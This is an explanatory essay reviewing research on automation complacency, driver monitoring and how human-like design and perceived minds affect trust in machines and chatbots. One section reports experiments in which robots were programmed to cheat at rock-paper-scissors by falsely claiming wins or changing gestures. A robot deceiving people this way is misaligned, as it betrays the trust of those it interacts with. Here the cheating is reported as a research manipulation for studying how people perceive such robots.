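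The experiment's design may also have made complacency self-sustaining, because participants who missed a failure didn't learn that they had missed it. Suppose someone working with the steadily poor computer catches a third of its seven failures in each block. She sees the red light come on nine times and notices two or three failures, so the computer seems about 80% accurate when its accuracy is really 56%. If she checked less, it would seem even more accurate. This doesn't explain why steady and alternating computers initially led to different amounts of checking, but it could help maintain the difference.

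### What later experiments found

People still missed failures when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre to test whether their position was the cause. Few aircraft systems fail several times in ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. People who were doing several tasks at once were more likely to miss the failure if it came late than if it came early.

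The most informative follow-up is Bagheri and Jamieson's 2004 replication, which used the same accuracy levels, 24 new participants and an eye tracker. They analyse its data in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. People with the steadily accurate computer again caught the fewest failures, and they looked at the gauges least often. But people with the steadily poor computer did about as well as those with an alternating one, so accuracy mattered too in this version.

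Bagheri and Jamieson's results partly supported the steadiness effect. They compared the groups on blocks in which the computer was 87.5% accurate, so that everyone had the same number of failures to find. People used to an alternating computer caught significantly more failures than people used to a steady one. In the low-accuracy blocks the difference was not significant, although the steady group did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

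Other studies also suggest that accuracy matters. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people on a similar simulation with low, moderate or high accuracy, and found that high, steady accuracy increased complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less accurate, though still fewer than people who monitored without automation. The original result for the steadily poor computer, which suggested that accuracy made no difference, now looks like the exception. The evidence that steadiness reduces checking is still good for a fairly accurate machine but uncertain for a poor one.

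### Drivers in partly automated cars

This problem now also occurs on the road, in cars that steer and brake themselves. De Waard and colleagues (1999) put people in a driving simulator with an automated highway system. When another car merged in front of them, the system failed to brake, and about half of the drivers did not take back control. The experiment shows how badly monitoring can fail when a system has worked well until then, but it had no comparison group with unsteady automation.

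Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed 20 drivers who took home a partially automated car for about a month. Some of the cars could keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead and steer to stay in the lane. When drivers first used this combination, they showed signs of disengagement about as often as when they drove by hand. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn their attention to something like a phone.

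These drivers were on real roads with their own safety at stake, so complacency can't be only a product of laboratory tasks in which nothing depends on the gauges. The cause is less clear, because over a month the drivers learned how accurate the system was as well as how steady it was. They also learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before the car warned them. Some of the change may have been a reasonable response to the system's good performance.

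Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They recorded people driving their own Teslas and examined the moments when drivers took over from Autopilot. Drivers generally remained attentive enough to step in when the situation became difficult. The two results are compatible, since Autopilot often needed help then and its users had recent evidence that it could go wrong. Takeovers and glances also measure different things, so a driver may look away more often and still look back in time for most difficulties.

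### Why would steadiness reduce checking?

Parasuraman and colleagues took their hypothesis from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who described a "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when she first uses it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way again. After a block or two with a computer that performs steadily, an operator decides what sort of machine it is and stops looking for evidence. If the computer's performance alternates, it keeps contradicting her view.

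In support of this explanation, Parasuraman and colleagues used it to predict in advance that the groups would start out alike and then separate, as they did. It also fits an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which people who had seen a decision aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. It also resembles the model that best described Strickland's students, in which the estimate changes slowly.

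But a fixed view can be unfavourable. Someone whose computer misses seven faults in every block might settle early on the view that it needs constant watching. The theory can explain why she would relax only if she formed too good an impression at the start. She might have done so because she didn't notice some of the failures, but the experiment didn't measure impressions, so this is a guess.

A different explanation is that people shift their attention from the automated task to the ones they have to do by hand, which is how Merritt and colleagues describe complacency. This explains why the effect in the 1993 experiment disappeared when people had nothing else to do. It may also explain why moving the gauges to the centre didn't help, since someone can look straight at a dial while thinking about fuel. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this explanation. People with the steadily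 accurate computer looked at the gauges less and less over the first three blocks, then began to look more often. By the eighth block they looked about as often as the others, but they still caught fewer failures.

Everyone in the main experiment had the same joystick and fuel tasks, so competition for attention can't by itself explain why one group neglected the gauges and another didn't. A fuller explanation needs some account of what steadiness adds, which could be premature commitment or simple habit. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated people's performance with a connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. If operators learn in a similar way, those who keep leaving the gauges alone without any consequence could get used to not responding to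 them, without forming any opinion of the computer. This would explain why handing the task back to the operator from time to time is a known remedy. But habit has the same trouble explaining the results for the steadily poor computer, which gave operators the most occasions to respond.

The oldest explanation is that vigilance declines with time, as it did among the people who watched Mackworth's clock. This can't explain the difference between steady and alternating automation, because both groups worked for the same length of time, and the alternating group's catch rate rose above 80% after the fourth block. It also doesn't fit the people who had only the gauges to watch, because they did well at a more monotonous job.

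People's minds wander more the longer they supervise a machine, and its accuracy seemed to matter little in one study. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 employees of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervise a drone's autopilot as it steered around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong way around an obstacle 7% of the time on one day and 40% on another. About every two minutes, participants reported what they had just been thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. They were about as common with the more accurate autopilot as with the less accurate one, even though participants trusted the less accurate one less and found it more demanding to supervise.

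People may therefore distrust a machine and still let their minds wander while monitoring it. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of accuracy, and it didn't test steadiness, since neither autopilot was designed to alternate between good and bad periods. Participants also had to click a button whenever the drone began or ended a manoeuvre, which may have kept them more alert than a pilot on a long flight. Gouraud and colleagues' earlier review describes a simulator study in which pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when higher levels of automation left them with nothing to do.

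### Could it be rational to check less?

Checking takes time, and a person who checked everything would gain little from having a machine. So some reduction in checking must be reasonable. A simple rule for when a check is worthwhile is:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and *c* is the time or effort a check takes. Suppose a wrong answer from a chatbot would take 60 minutes to correct, and a two-minute check would find 80% of errors. Checking is worthwhile if *p* is greater than 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 4%. If one answer in 100 is wrong, a check takes two minutes and saves about half a minute on average. If one in eight is wrong, it saves six minutes on average.

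The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the traveller with the stopover gets the visa rule wrong, she might lose a whole day, or 1,440 minutes. Ten minutes on the embassy's website would almost certainly reveal the mistake, so let *q* be 0.95. Checking then saves time on average if the chatbot's error rate is above about 0.7%, so she should look up the rule even if the chatbot is right 99 times out of 100. The same reasoning applies to a programmer deciding how closely to read AI-written code.

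This rule can explain why someone relaxes with a very accurate system. It explains much less well why people relax with one that is steadily right 56% of the time. With the figures from the first example, checking an output from that system would take two minutes and save an average of 21. The effort of checking and the losses from failures were different in the laboratory, but whatever they were, a failure was 3.5 times as likely with the steadily poor computer as with the steadily accurate one, so a check was worth correspondingly more.

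As a defender of rational complacency could point out, steadiness reduces one benefit of checking that the formula leaves out. Besides catching errors, a check shows how accurate the machine currently is. This is useful when accuracy keeps changing, but an operator who already knows that a steady machine is right 56% of the time learns little about its accuracy from another check. She still has to find the seven faults it misses in the next ten minutes, and knowing its failure rate doesn't tell her which ones they are.

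The replication fits the rational account better. Suppose that, given everything else participants had to do, watching the gauges was worthwhile only if the computer missed more than 20% of the faults. People with the steadily accurate computer, which missed 12.5%, should not have checked it. People with the alternating computer couldn't be sure when it would get worse, so they should have checked it based on its average miss rate of 28%. People with the steadily poor computer, which missed 44%, should have checked too. Bagheri and Jamieson found roughly this pattern. The 1993 experiment contradicts the account only because people with the steadily poor computer didn't check enough, and that group was probably no larger than the six-person group in the replication.

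A stronger objection applies to both experiments. People with the alternating computer caught far more failures than people with the steadily accurate one, without performing measurably worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. If close monitoring interferes so little with the other tasks, it should be worthwhile even when the computer misses only one fault in eight. Checking less would make sense only if it saved the steady group something the experimenters didn't measure, such as effort. That is possible, since watching gauges is tiring and nobody's life depended on them. But participants would then have been sensibly looking after their own comfort, which is different from doing the assigned job efficiently.

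Even a user who applies the formula correctly can go wrong over time, because she has to estimate the error rate *p* and learns about it largely by checking. If she stops checking after 50 right answers and the system then gets worse, she may keep using an outdated error rate. An occasional check below the threshold therefore has value beyond the errors it catches, because it helps her keep her estimate up to date.

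### How much checking is enough?

To call someone complacent, we need to know how much checking the situation warrants. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that most researchers had not established this and had simply inferred complacency from missed failures. But even a person who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the fuel display when a pointer drifts on another one. In their view, only someone who looks less often than an optimal observer is complacent. Moray (2003) added that an operator can also look too often, which he called scepticism.

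Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that nobody can sustain attention without interruption, however much the task demands it. If they are right, everyone would count as complacent under a standard that treats every missed failure as complacency.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for the flight simulator. They gave each of the three jobs an error score between 0 and 1: the share of automation failures missed, the share of time the joystick target was out of bounds, and the share of time the fuel was outside its limits. Looking at a display more often lowers its score, but a person can look at only one display at a time, and Bagheri and Jamieson allowed one look per second. They estimated how quickly each score fell by having a few people look at a display in time with a metronome. They then calculated that the total score would be lowest if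 a person looked at the joystick display about every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

This optimum was almost the same for the accurate computer and the poor one. A fault lasted ten seconds and came without warning, so an operator had to look just as often to catch all of two faults as all of seven. But this result depends on scoring operators by the share of failures they missed. If every missed failure counted as an equal loss, as in the checking formula, operators would need to check the gauges more when the computer was poor.

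By this standard, people with the steadily accurate computer watched the gauges too little. Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless concluded that they weren't complacent, because their monitoring improved after the third block, while complacency is supposed to develop with long exposure to a reliable machine. That conclusion depends on defining complacency as something that grows over time. If complacency just means checking too little, these people were complacent for the first part of the experiment and then partly corrected themselves. The data do count against the idea that people watch a steady machine less and less the longer they use it.

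Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, arguing that researchers had mistaken the everyday word "complacency" for an explanation. An investigator finds that a pilot didn't check an instrument, calls this complacency, and then says the pilot failed to check because of complacency. Merritt and colleagues similarly object to inferring complacency only from errors, since this partly defines the cause by its supposed effect. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that researchers can measure such constructs separately from the failures they explain, and that many experiments support the constructs.

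The criticism works well against accident reports, where the missed instrument is often the only evidence, but it is much weaker against the experiments. The 1993 experimenters changed the computer's steadiness and counted how many failures people caught, so they didn't have to assume anything about the operators' state of mind. In the replication, an eye tracker also recorded where people looked, whether or not a failure occurred. Both measurements can show that two groups with the same instructions and the same other tasks monitored the gauges differently, without any standard of optimal checking. Such a standard is needed to claim that one group checked too little. The most useful evidence for that claim may be the alternating group's results, which show how many more failures people could catch without doing worse at anything else the experimenters measured.

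## What did experiments with cars and robots find about perceived minds?

People had little reason to believe that the pumps and gauge monitors in these older experiments could think or feel. Testing whether a perceived mind changes trust requires a machine that seems more like a person to some participants than to others. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tried this with a self-driving car in *The Mind in the Machine*, and their experiment is still among the best evidence that perceived minds raise trust.

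### A car called Iris

Researchers randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice.

After a drive of about six minutes, participants answered four questions about how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and work out a route. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary car averaged 2.6, the plain self-driving car 5.9 and Iris 7.3. The name and voice made the car seem more like something with a mind.

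They had less effect on reported trust. Participants answered eight questions on topics such as how safe they would feel if they owned the car and how willing they were to give up control to it. People in either self-driving car reported more trust than people in the ordinary one. The difference between Iris and the plain self-driving car was about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the group averages, and was not statistically significant. An experiment with 30-odd people per group would often fail to detect an effect of that size, so the voice may have raised reported trust a little.

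The clearer result came from a second drive, in which another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. Only one person in the experiment avoided the crash. Waytz, Heafner and Epley reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer. They recorded how much each person's heart rate rose, asked students to rate how startled each driver looked on video, and combined the two into a measure they call behavioural trust. People in Iris scored 0.68 standard deviations higher on this measure than people in the plain self-driving car, a fairly large difference. When the experimenters averaged the questionnaire answers and the crash reactions, people in Iris scored 0.48 higher.

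Staying calm in a crash is not a form of reliance, and it probably doesn't measure trust in the car either. People who drove the ordinary car reported trusting it far less than people in the plain self-driving car trusted theirs, yet the two groups reacted about equally to the crash. Iris's voice may simply have soothed people, as a passenger's might.

The experimenters also recorded how long people looked away from the simulated road, which is a closer measure of vigilance. People looked away 2.8% of the time in the plain self-driving car and 2.7% in Iris. Both figures are so low that the experiment could hardly have found a difference. Six minutes may also be too short for one to develop, whereas the drivers in Reagan's field trial had a month to get used to their cars.

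Waytz, Heafner and Epley also used a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable could be transmitting the effect of another. They found that ratings of the car's mind could account for the effect of the type of car on trust. But the analysis included the ordinary car, and the mind ratings rose by 3.2 points between the ordinary car and the plain self-driving one, compared with 1.4 points between the plain one and Iris. Much of the pattern may therefore come from people thinking that a self-driving car is smarter, and safer to hand the driving to, than an ordinary one. The questions about mind were also close to questions about driving skill, since any good driver anticipates what is about to happen, and none were about whether Iris could feel fear or pleasure.

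Participants also blamed Iris for the crash less than they blamed the plain self-driving car, by 0.44 standard deviations. The other driver was clearly at fault, so we can't tell from this how people would react to Iris's own mistakes.

### Advisers that get worse

In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) studied how people react to a machine's own mistakes. In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less accurate. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, especially when uncertainty was greater. The researchers call this trust resilience. Giving the advisers human-like ways of repairing trust largely removed the differences between them.

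The advice was getting worse, so people who showed "resilience" by continuing to trust the human-like advisers trusted them too much. If belief in a mind caused this, then that belief weakened the effect of poor performance on trust.

However, a computer and a human differ in more than how much mind people see in them. If people expect a computer to be perfect and a person to make occasional mistakes, the same error is more surprising from the computer, and under the delta rule a bigger surprise lowers trust more. People may also expect, as participants in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments did, that a human will notice a mistake and do better next time. The result about repairing trust fits that idea, since an apology, for example, suggests that the adviser has registered the error and may correct it. That is a reason to expect better advice whether or not the adviser has a mind.

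The effect has also proved hard to reproduce. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The accuracy of the help fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust fell differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The result isn't decisive, because everyone worked with all four advisers at all four levels of accuracy. If the words were evenly spread, each combination got only six, which left little time for trust to build before accuracy fell. But in the older pasteuriser experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, trust in a supposed human partner also dropped quickly when performance declined.

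### When ratings and decisions disagree

Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, measured how much people said they trusted a partner and whether they took its advice. Participants worked towards a shared goal with a partner that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. Kulms (2018), in *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation*, describes the tasks used in this line of research, which are puzzles similar to Tetris. People reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was.

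One explanation is that people can't judge a system's accuracy from its appearance. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023), participants saw an automated adviser as either a realistic humanoid robot or a disembodied camera eye. Based on this explanation, the paper predicted that the humanoid might seem more trustworthy but wouldn't make people better at using correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. As the title indicates, meaningful communication helped people do this, but a human-like appearance didn't.

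Other studies have found similar gaps between impressions and behaviour. *Mobile Health Interventions* (2019) describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students learned the opinions of fictional participants shown as a text box, a stick figure or a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the text box. *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Wellington, found that a robot's appearance made no difference to how far it misled people. Participants watched a video of a crime, then read a witness statement containing false details, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between.

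In cars, too, *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) links compliance with an in-car assistant to its reliability and transparency. *Driving With Agents* (2022) reports that findings are inconsistent on how human-like such an assistant should be.

These results don't rule out an effect of human-like design on reliance. Someone playing a puzzle game can often see whether a suggested move is good, so she has little need to consider who suggested it. She has much less to go on when a chatbot tells her she needs no visa. A null result in a puzzle game is therefore weak evidence about cases where people can't easily judge the advice itself. De Visser's finding that human-likeness mattered more under uncertainty fits this distinction and suggests that those cases are the most important.

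### What else does a voice change?

Even if Iris's voice did make people trust the car more, belief in a mind need not be the reason. Waytz, Heafner and Epley used nearly the same script in both self-driving cars. It described the car's features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The experimenter read it aloud in the plain car, while Iris's recorded voice delivered it in the other.

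But the same words can be evidence of different things from different speakers. A driver who hears an experimenter mention a bend ahead learns that the experimenter knows the route, but if the car mentions it, she has some reason to think that the car has detected the bend and will steer round it. She might trust the car more for that reason while still regarding it as just a well-made machine. She might also take a polished voice as a sign that the manufacturer spent money on the rest of the car, or just find the voice pleasant company.

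The problem is worse in studies that also change the medium. *Mobile Health Interventions* criticises experiments that confound human-likeness with modality, the form in which the machine communicates. If people trust a talking character more than a page of text, the reason may be that they heard the information instead of reading it.

Human-like design is also an imprecise way to change what people believe about a machine's mind, because it alters several beliefs at once, as Colombatto and colleagues point out. A face might make a robot seem both cleverer and more emotional, and one of those beliefs could increase reliance while the other reduces it. Such design may sometimes leave beliefs about the mind unchanged. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund thesis that used video-based methods, found that people saw broadly similar minds in artificial agents that looked and behaved differently.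 It also found that people may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its human-like traits.

### Does unpredictable behaviour make people see a mind?

In all these experiments, the researchers changed how human-like a machine was and looked for a change in trust. But a machine's behaviour could also affect whether people see a mind in it. For example, people usually complain that their computer has a mind of its own when it has just crashed.

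Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, offer a theory that would explain this. They propose three influences on how readily people see human-like minds in other things. People do so more when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, for instance because a robot has a face. They also do so more when they lack social contact, and when they want to explain and understand how something behaves, a motive the researchers call effectance motivation. An erratic machine gives people more to explain, so they should see more of a mind in it.

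In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains why supposing that a machine has a mind can help people predict it. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The owner of an alarm clock on wheels that drives away when she presses the snooze button could try any of them. Taking the physical stance, she would work out the clock's path from its battery charge, its weight and the friction of the carpet. This could work in principle but requires far more knowledge than she has. Taking the design stance, she would assume that the clock does what its makers built it to do, and so expect it to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. Taking the intentional stance, she would treat the clock as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. She would reason that it wants her out of bed and knows she can reach the bedside table, so it will head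 for the far side of the wardrobe.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour in enough detail. Many philosophers think that having beliefs requires more than this, but people can use the intentional stance without settling the question. A traveller who says that a chatbot "thinks I have a British passport" may just have found the quickest way to predict its next answer. In that case, her belief about its mind is partly a belief about how it will behave. This applies only to beliefs and goals, and so to attributions of intelligence, because the intentional stance gives her no reason to think that the chatbot enjoys helping her.

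Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the theory in six studies, beginning with surveys of students. The more often a student's computer malfunctioned, the more the student said that it seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or to behave as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). These surveys can't show which came first, and a student who knows little about computers might both have more trouble with them and describe them more loosely.

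The experimenters next varied predictability directly. Thirty-two people read about 30 robotic gadgets, including a wheeled alarm clock called Clocky. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, the description said only that Clocky would do one or the other. Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to answer literally. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings averaged 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones, which the experimenters calculated as a difference of about one standard deviation.

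Participants were consistent enough to make that a large effect statistically, but both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability mostly made people a little less sure that a gadget had no mind. The descriptions also varied control along with predictability, since the owner could program only the predictable gadgets. The mind rating combined intentions, consciousness and emotion, so it doesn't show whether people thought the unpredictable gadgets were cleverer or more capable of feeling.

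People also rated gadgets described as unpredictable as less efficient than those described as predictable (3.34 versus 4.11). This effect was larger than the one on perceived minds.

In another study, 55 visitors to a science museum in Chicago put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. Its answers were random, with five yeses and five noes for some visitors, eight yeses for others, and eight noes for the rest. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors gave the evenly split robot a mind rating of 1.87, compared with 1.57 for the robot that mostly said yes and 1.26 for the one that mostly said no. The difference between the first two ratings was not statistically significant. Unpredictability may also not be the only reason the evenly split robot was rated highest. If a visitor's questions called for a mixture of answers, a robot that gave a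 mixture would seem to be considering each question, while one that kept saying no would seem to be ignoring them.

The next study avoids this problem because everyone saw the same behaviour. Sixty-three people watched videos of a robot doing things like putting away dishes. Some predicted how each video would end, earning a dollar for each correct prediction, while the others only watched. Those who made predictions rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, and the others rated it at 1.65. Wanting to predict a machine therefore seems enough to make people see slightly more mind in it, though making the predictions may also have led them to watch more closely.

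Seeing a mind in something also made it feel easier to predict. Participants watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and the experimenters told them to think of two in human terms and describe the other two objectively. Participants felt they understood the humanised ones better and could better predict what they would do, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experimenters didn't check whether anyone's predictions improved.

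That distinction matters because the intentional stance shouldn't help anyone predict a gadget that acts at random. If Clocky is as likely to run away as to jump on its owner, attributing desires to it won't help her predict which it will do. On Dennett's account, she would more naturally take the physical stance, as a repairer does when checking the battery of a machine that no longer does what its makers intended. People who see a mind in a malfunctioning computer may feel they understand it better without being any better at predicting what it will do.

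People may also have been speaking figuratively, despite the instructions. To check, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people as they rated the gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that people also use when thinking about other people's minds. This is some evidence that they meant their ratings literally, but the same region is also involved in other processes, including responses to reward and prediction errors.

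### Robots that cheat

Cheating is surprising behaviour that the intentional stance explains very well. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and Scassellati, 2020) builds on an experiment by Short and colleagues (2010) in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot. The robot played fairly, claimed to have won when it had lost, or changed its hand gesture after seeing the human's. People rated the cheating robots as less fair and honest, and attributed more of a mind to them.

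A robot that changes its gesture also moves more, and movement alone might make it seem more alive. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) therefore had the robot change its gesture in every condition, sometimes to win and sometimes to lose or draw. People were more likely to notice the change, and to protest, when the robot turned a loss into a win.

A robot that cheated to lose provoked a weaker reaction than one that cheated to win, even though cheating to lose is odder, so surprise alone probably doesn't explain the reaction. People seem to respond more when surprising behaviour serves an obvious goal. A robot that switches from rock to paper just in time to win looks as if it wants to win, and anyone who thinks so can predict that it will cheat again. Cheating and random behaviour therefore probably affect people for different reasons, even though both are unexpected.

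### One cause with two effects

In the gadget study, the same change in the descriptions raised ratings of mind and lowered ratings of efficiency. The random faults in the pasteuriser experiments might suggest that erratic behaviour also makes people rely on a machine less. If so, mind attribution and reliance could be negatively correlated without either affecting the other.

Suppose that 100 people use a steady assistant and 100 use an erratic one. On average, users of the steady assistant follow its advice 60% of the time and rate how much of a mind it has at 20 out of 100. Users of the erratic one follow its advice 45% of the time and rate its mind at 30. Within each group, both measures have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated with each other. A researcher who surveyed all 200 users without recording which assistant they had would find a correlation of about −0.27.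 She might conclude that seeing a mind in an assistant makes people less likely to follow its advice, even though the correlation came entirely from the difference between the steady and erratic assistants.

The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. Seeing a mind in a machine makes it feel more predictable, which might make people more willing to rely on it. Suppose this produces a correlation of +0.2 between mind ratings and reliance within each group, with the averages and standard deviations unchanged. The correlation across all 200 users would still be about −0.13.

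It is unclear how often this happens outside an invented example, because none of the studies by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues measured reliance, and unpredictability didn't always make a machine seem worse. Museum visitors liked the evenly split Asimo about as much as the others and rated it about as efficient. People may tolerate erratic behaviour in a robot they chat to for fun, but mind it more in an alarm clock. The distortion should therefore be greatest for machines people use to get a job done, because that is where unpredictable behaviour gives them the most reason to stop relying on the machine.

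## Do people who see a mind in a chatbot follow its advice more?

Colombatto and colleagues found that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not follow its advice more. More than half of the 410 Americans in their experiment thought ChatGPT might have some conscious experience, and the rest thought it clearly had none. The researchers could therefore compare people with different beliefs about the same chatbot, without giving it a face or a voice that might affect reliance for other reasons.

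### Forty questions about countries

Each participant answered 40 of the population questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, and could switch answers after seeing the advice. To control the advice's accuracy and format, the experimenters took it from ten people who had done the task earlier, though participants believed it came from ChatGPT. Participants also rated how clearly ChatGPT has conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 22, but the median was 6, and 43% of participants chose the lowest point.

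The correlation between these ratings and how often people switched to ChatGPT's answer was −0.10. Colombatto and colleagues interpreted it using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 50 times as probable if the ratings and switching were unrelated as if people who saw more consciousness followed more advice. But they were only about twice as probable if the two were unrelated as if they were related in either direction. A positive link therefore looks unlikely, while a weak negative one remains possible. The second comparison stayed inconclusive even though the experimenters extended recruitment from a planned 200 participants to 500, of whom they excluded 90.

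The results were clearer for the twenty other capacities. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more, and people who attributed more experience to it, such as hope or fear, followed it less. These opposite tendencies may have roughly cancelled out in the consciousness ratings.

The link with intelligence is modest, though the evidence for it is strong. Colombatto and colleagues describe the link itself as strong. Their regression predicts that if two people both see no feeling in ChatGPT, but one rates its intelligence 25 points higher (about one standard deviation), that person would switch in about 8 percentage points more of the disagreements. Switching rates varied far more between participants, with a standard deviation of over 35 points.

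Questionnaires alone would have suggested that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people rely on it more. People who rated it as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25). A habit of giving high ratings to everything probably doesn't explain this, because it should have produced a similar correlation with reported trust in ChatGPT on the country questions, which was only 0.11. Perhaps the words "in general" made people think of personal advice, where a mind might seem more useful. This difference between reported trust and behaviour resembles the result of Kulms and Kopp's puzzle game, in which human-like partners got higher trust ratings but no more compliance.

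Advice-taking didn't follow the accuracy of the advice either. Participants who happened to receive better advice were no more willing to take it, and people switched in 57% of disagreements in the first half of the task and 60% in the second. Participants also weren't good at telling which advice to take. They had to say which of two countries was larger, so when they disagreed with the advice, exactly one of the two answers was right. The advice was about as accurate overall as participants' first answers (62% and 63%), so it was right in about half of the disagreements. Final answers were barely more accurate than first answers. These figures imply that people switched roughly 60% of the time when the advice was right and 57% when it was wrong.

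This is a weak test of the behavioural explanation, because there was no feedback and the advice varied little in accuracy, since all of it came from ordinary people doing the same task. The real ChatGPT would probably have done much better on such questions, so someone who switched often may have been relying sensibly on what they knew of its record. People who used chatbots more often did not take noticeably more of the advice, which is slight evidence against this, but frequency of use is a poor measure of how well a chatbot has served someone.

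### What can one correlation show?

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that attributions of intelligence "enhanced trust", but they didn't change anyone's beliefs, so they can't rule out that past help from ChatGPT led people both to see it as intelligent and to trust it. General attitudes to technology could also explain the link, since someone who dislikes technology might neither think ChatGPT clever nor follow its advice.

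Something other than belief could also explain why participants who attributed more experience, such as hope and fear, to ChatGPT followed its advice less. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and followed its advice less, and they may differ from other people in many ways. Careless answers could also make participants seem to believe in ChatGPT's feelings and reject its advice. Most people rate hope and fear near the bottom of the scale, so someone who clicks at random will give a much higher rating than average. That person might also press "no" whenever offered a chance to reconsider, in order to finish sooner.

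The experimenters guarded against this by occasionally asking which country ChatGPT had just chosen, and they excluded 82 people who got fewer than 70% of the answers right. That removes the worst cases, but each check came up on only about one trial in ten, and someone who guessed on four of them would still pass nearly a third of the time. The link with intelligence is harder to explain this way, because it runs in the opposite direction and intelligence ratings averaged near the middle of the scale.

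The choice of task matters too. It isn't obvious why a machine that feels hope would be better at comparing Colombia with Germany, and a user might reasonably think it would be worse. A user asking how to end a friendship might want advice from something that knows what hurt is like, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that attributing experience to a chatbot could matter more for questions like that. Participants also lost nothing by getting a country question wrong.

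The result weakens the common worry that people who call a chatbot conscious are especially likely to do whatever it tells them, at least on factual questions. It doesn't show whether believing in a chatbot's mind changes what a person does. To test that, researchers have to change the belief. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with short videos, but most experimenters have changed the chatbot instead.

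### A more human-like chatbot

The largest such experiment involved 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*). Each person chatted in their own language for four or five minutes with a version of the chatbot GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was an AI.

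The experimenters varied the chatbot's design and sociability independently. The human-like design had a name (Alex in English), a human emoji and an informal tone, and its replies varied in speed and length. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, uniform way. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable versions kept to facts and the task. These combinations gave four chatbots, each with about 600 users.

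Afterwards people played a trust game with the chatbot. A player received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. If she sent 40 points, the chatbot got 120, so she finished with 120 points if it returned half and 60 if it returned nothing. The experimenters measured trust by the number of points she sent.

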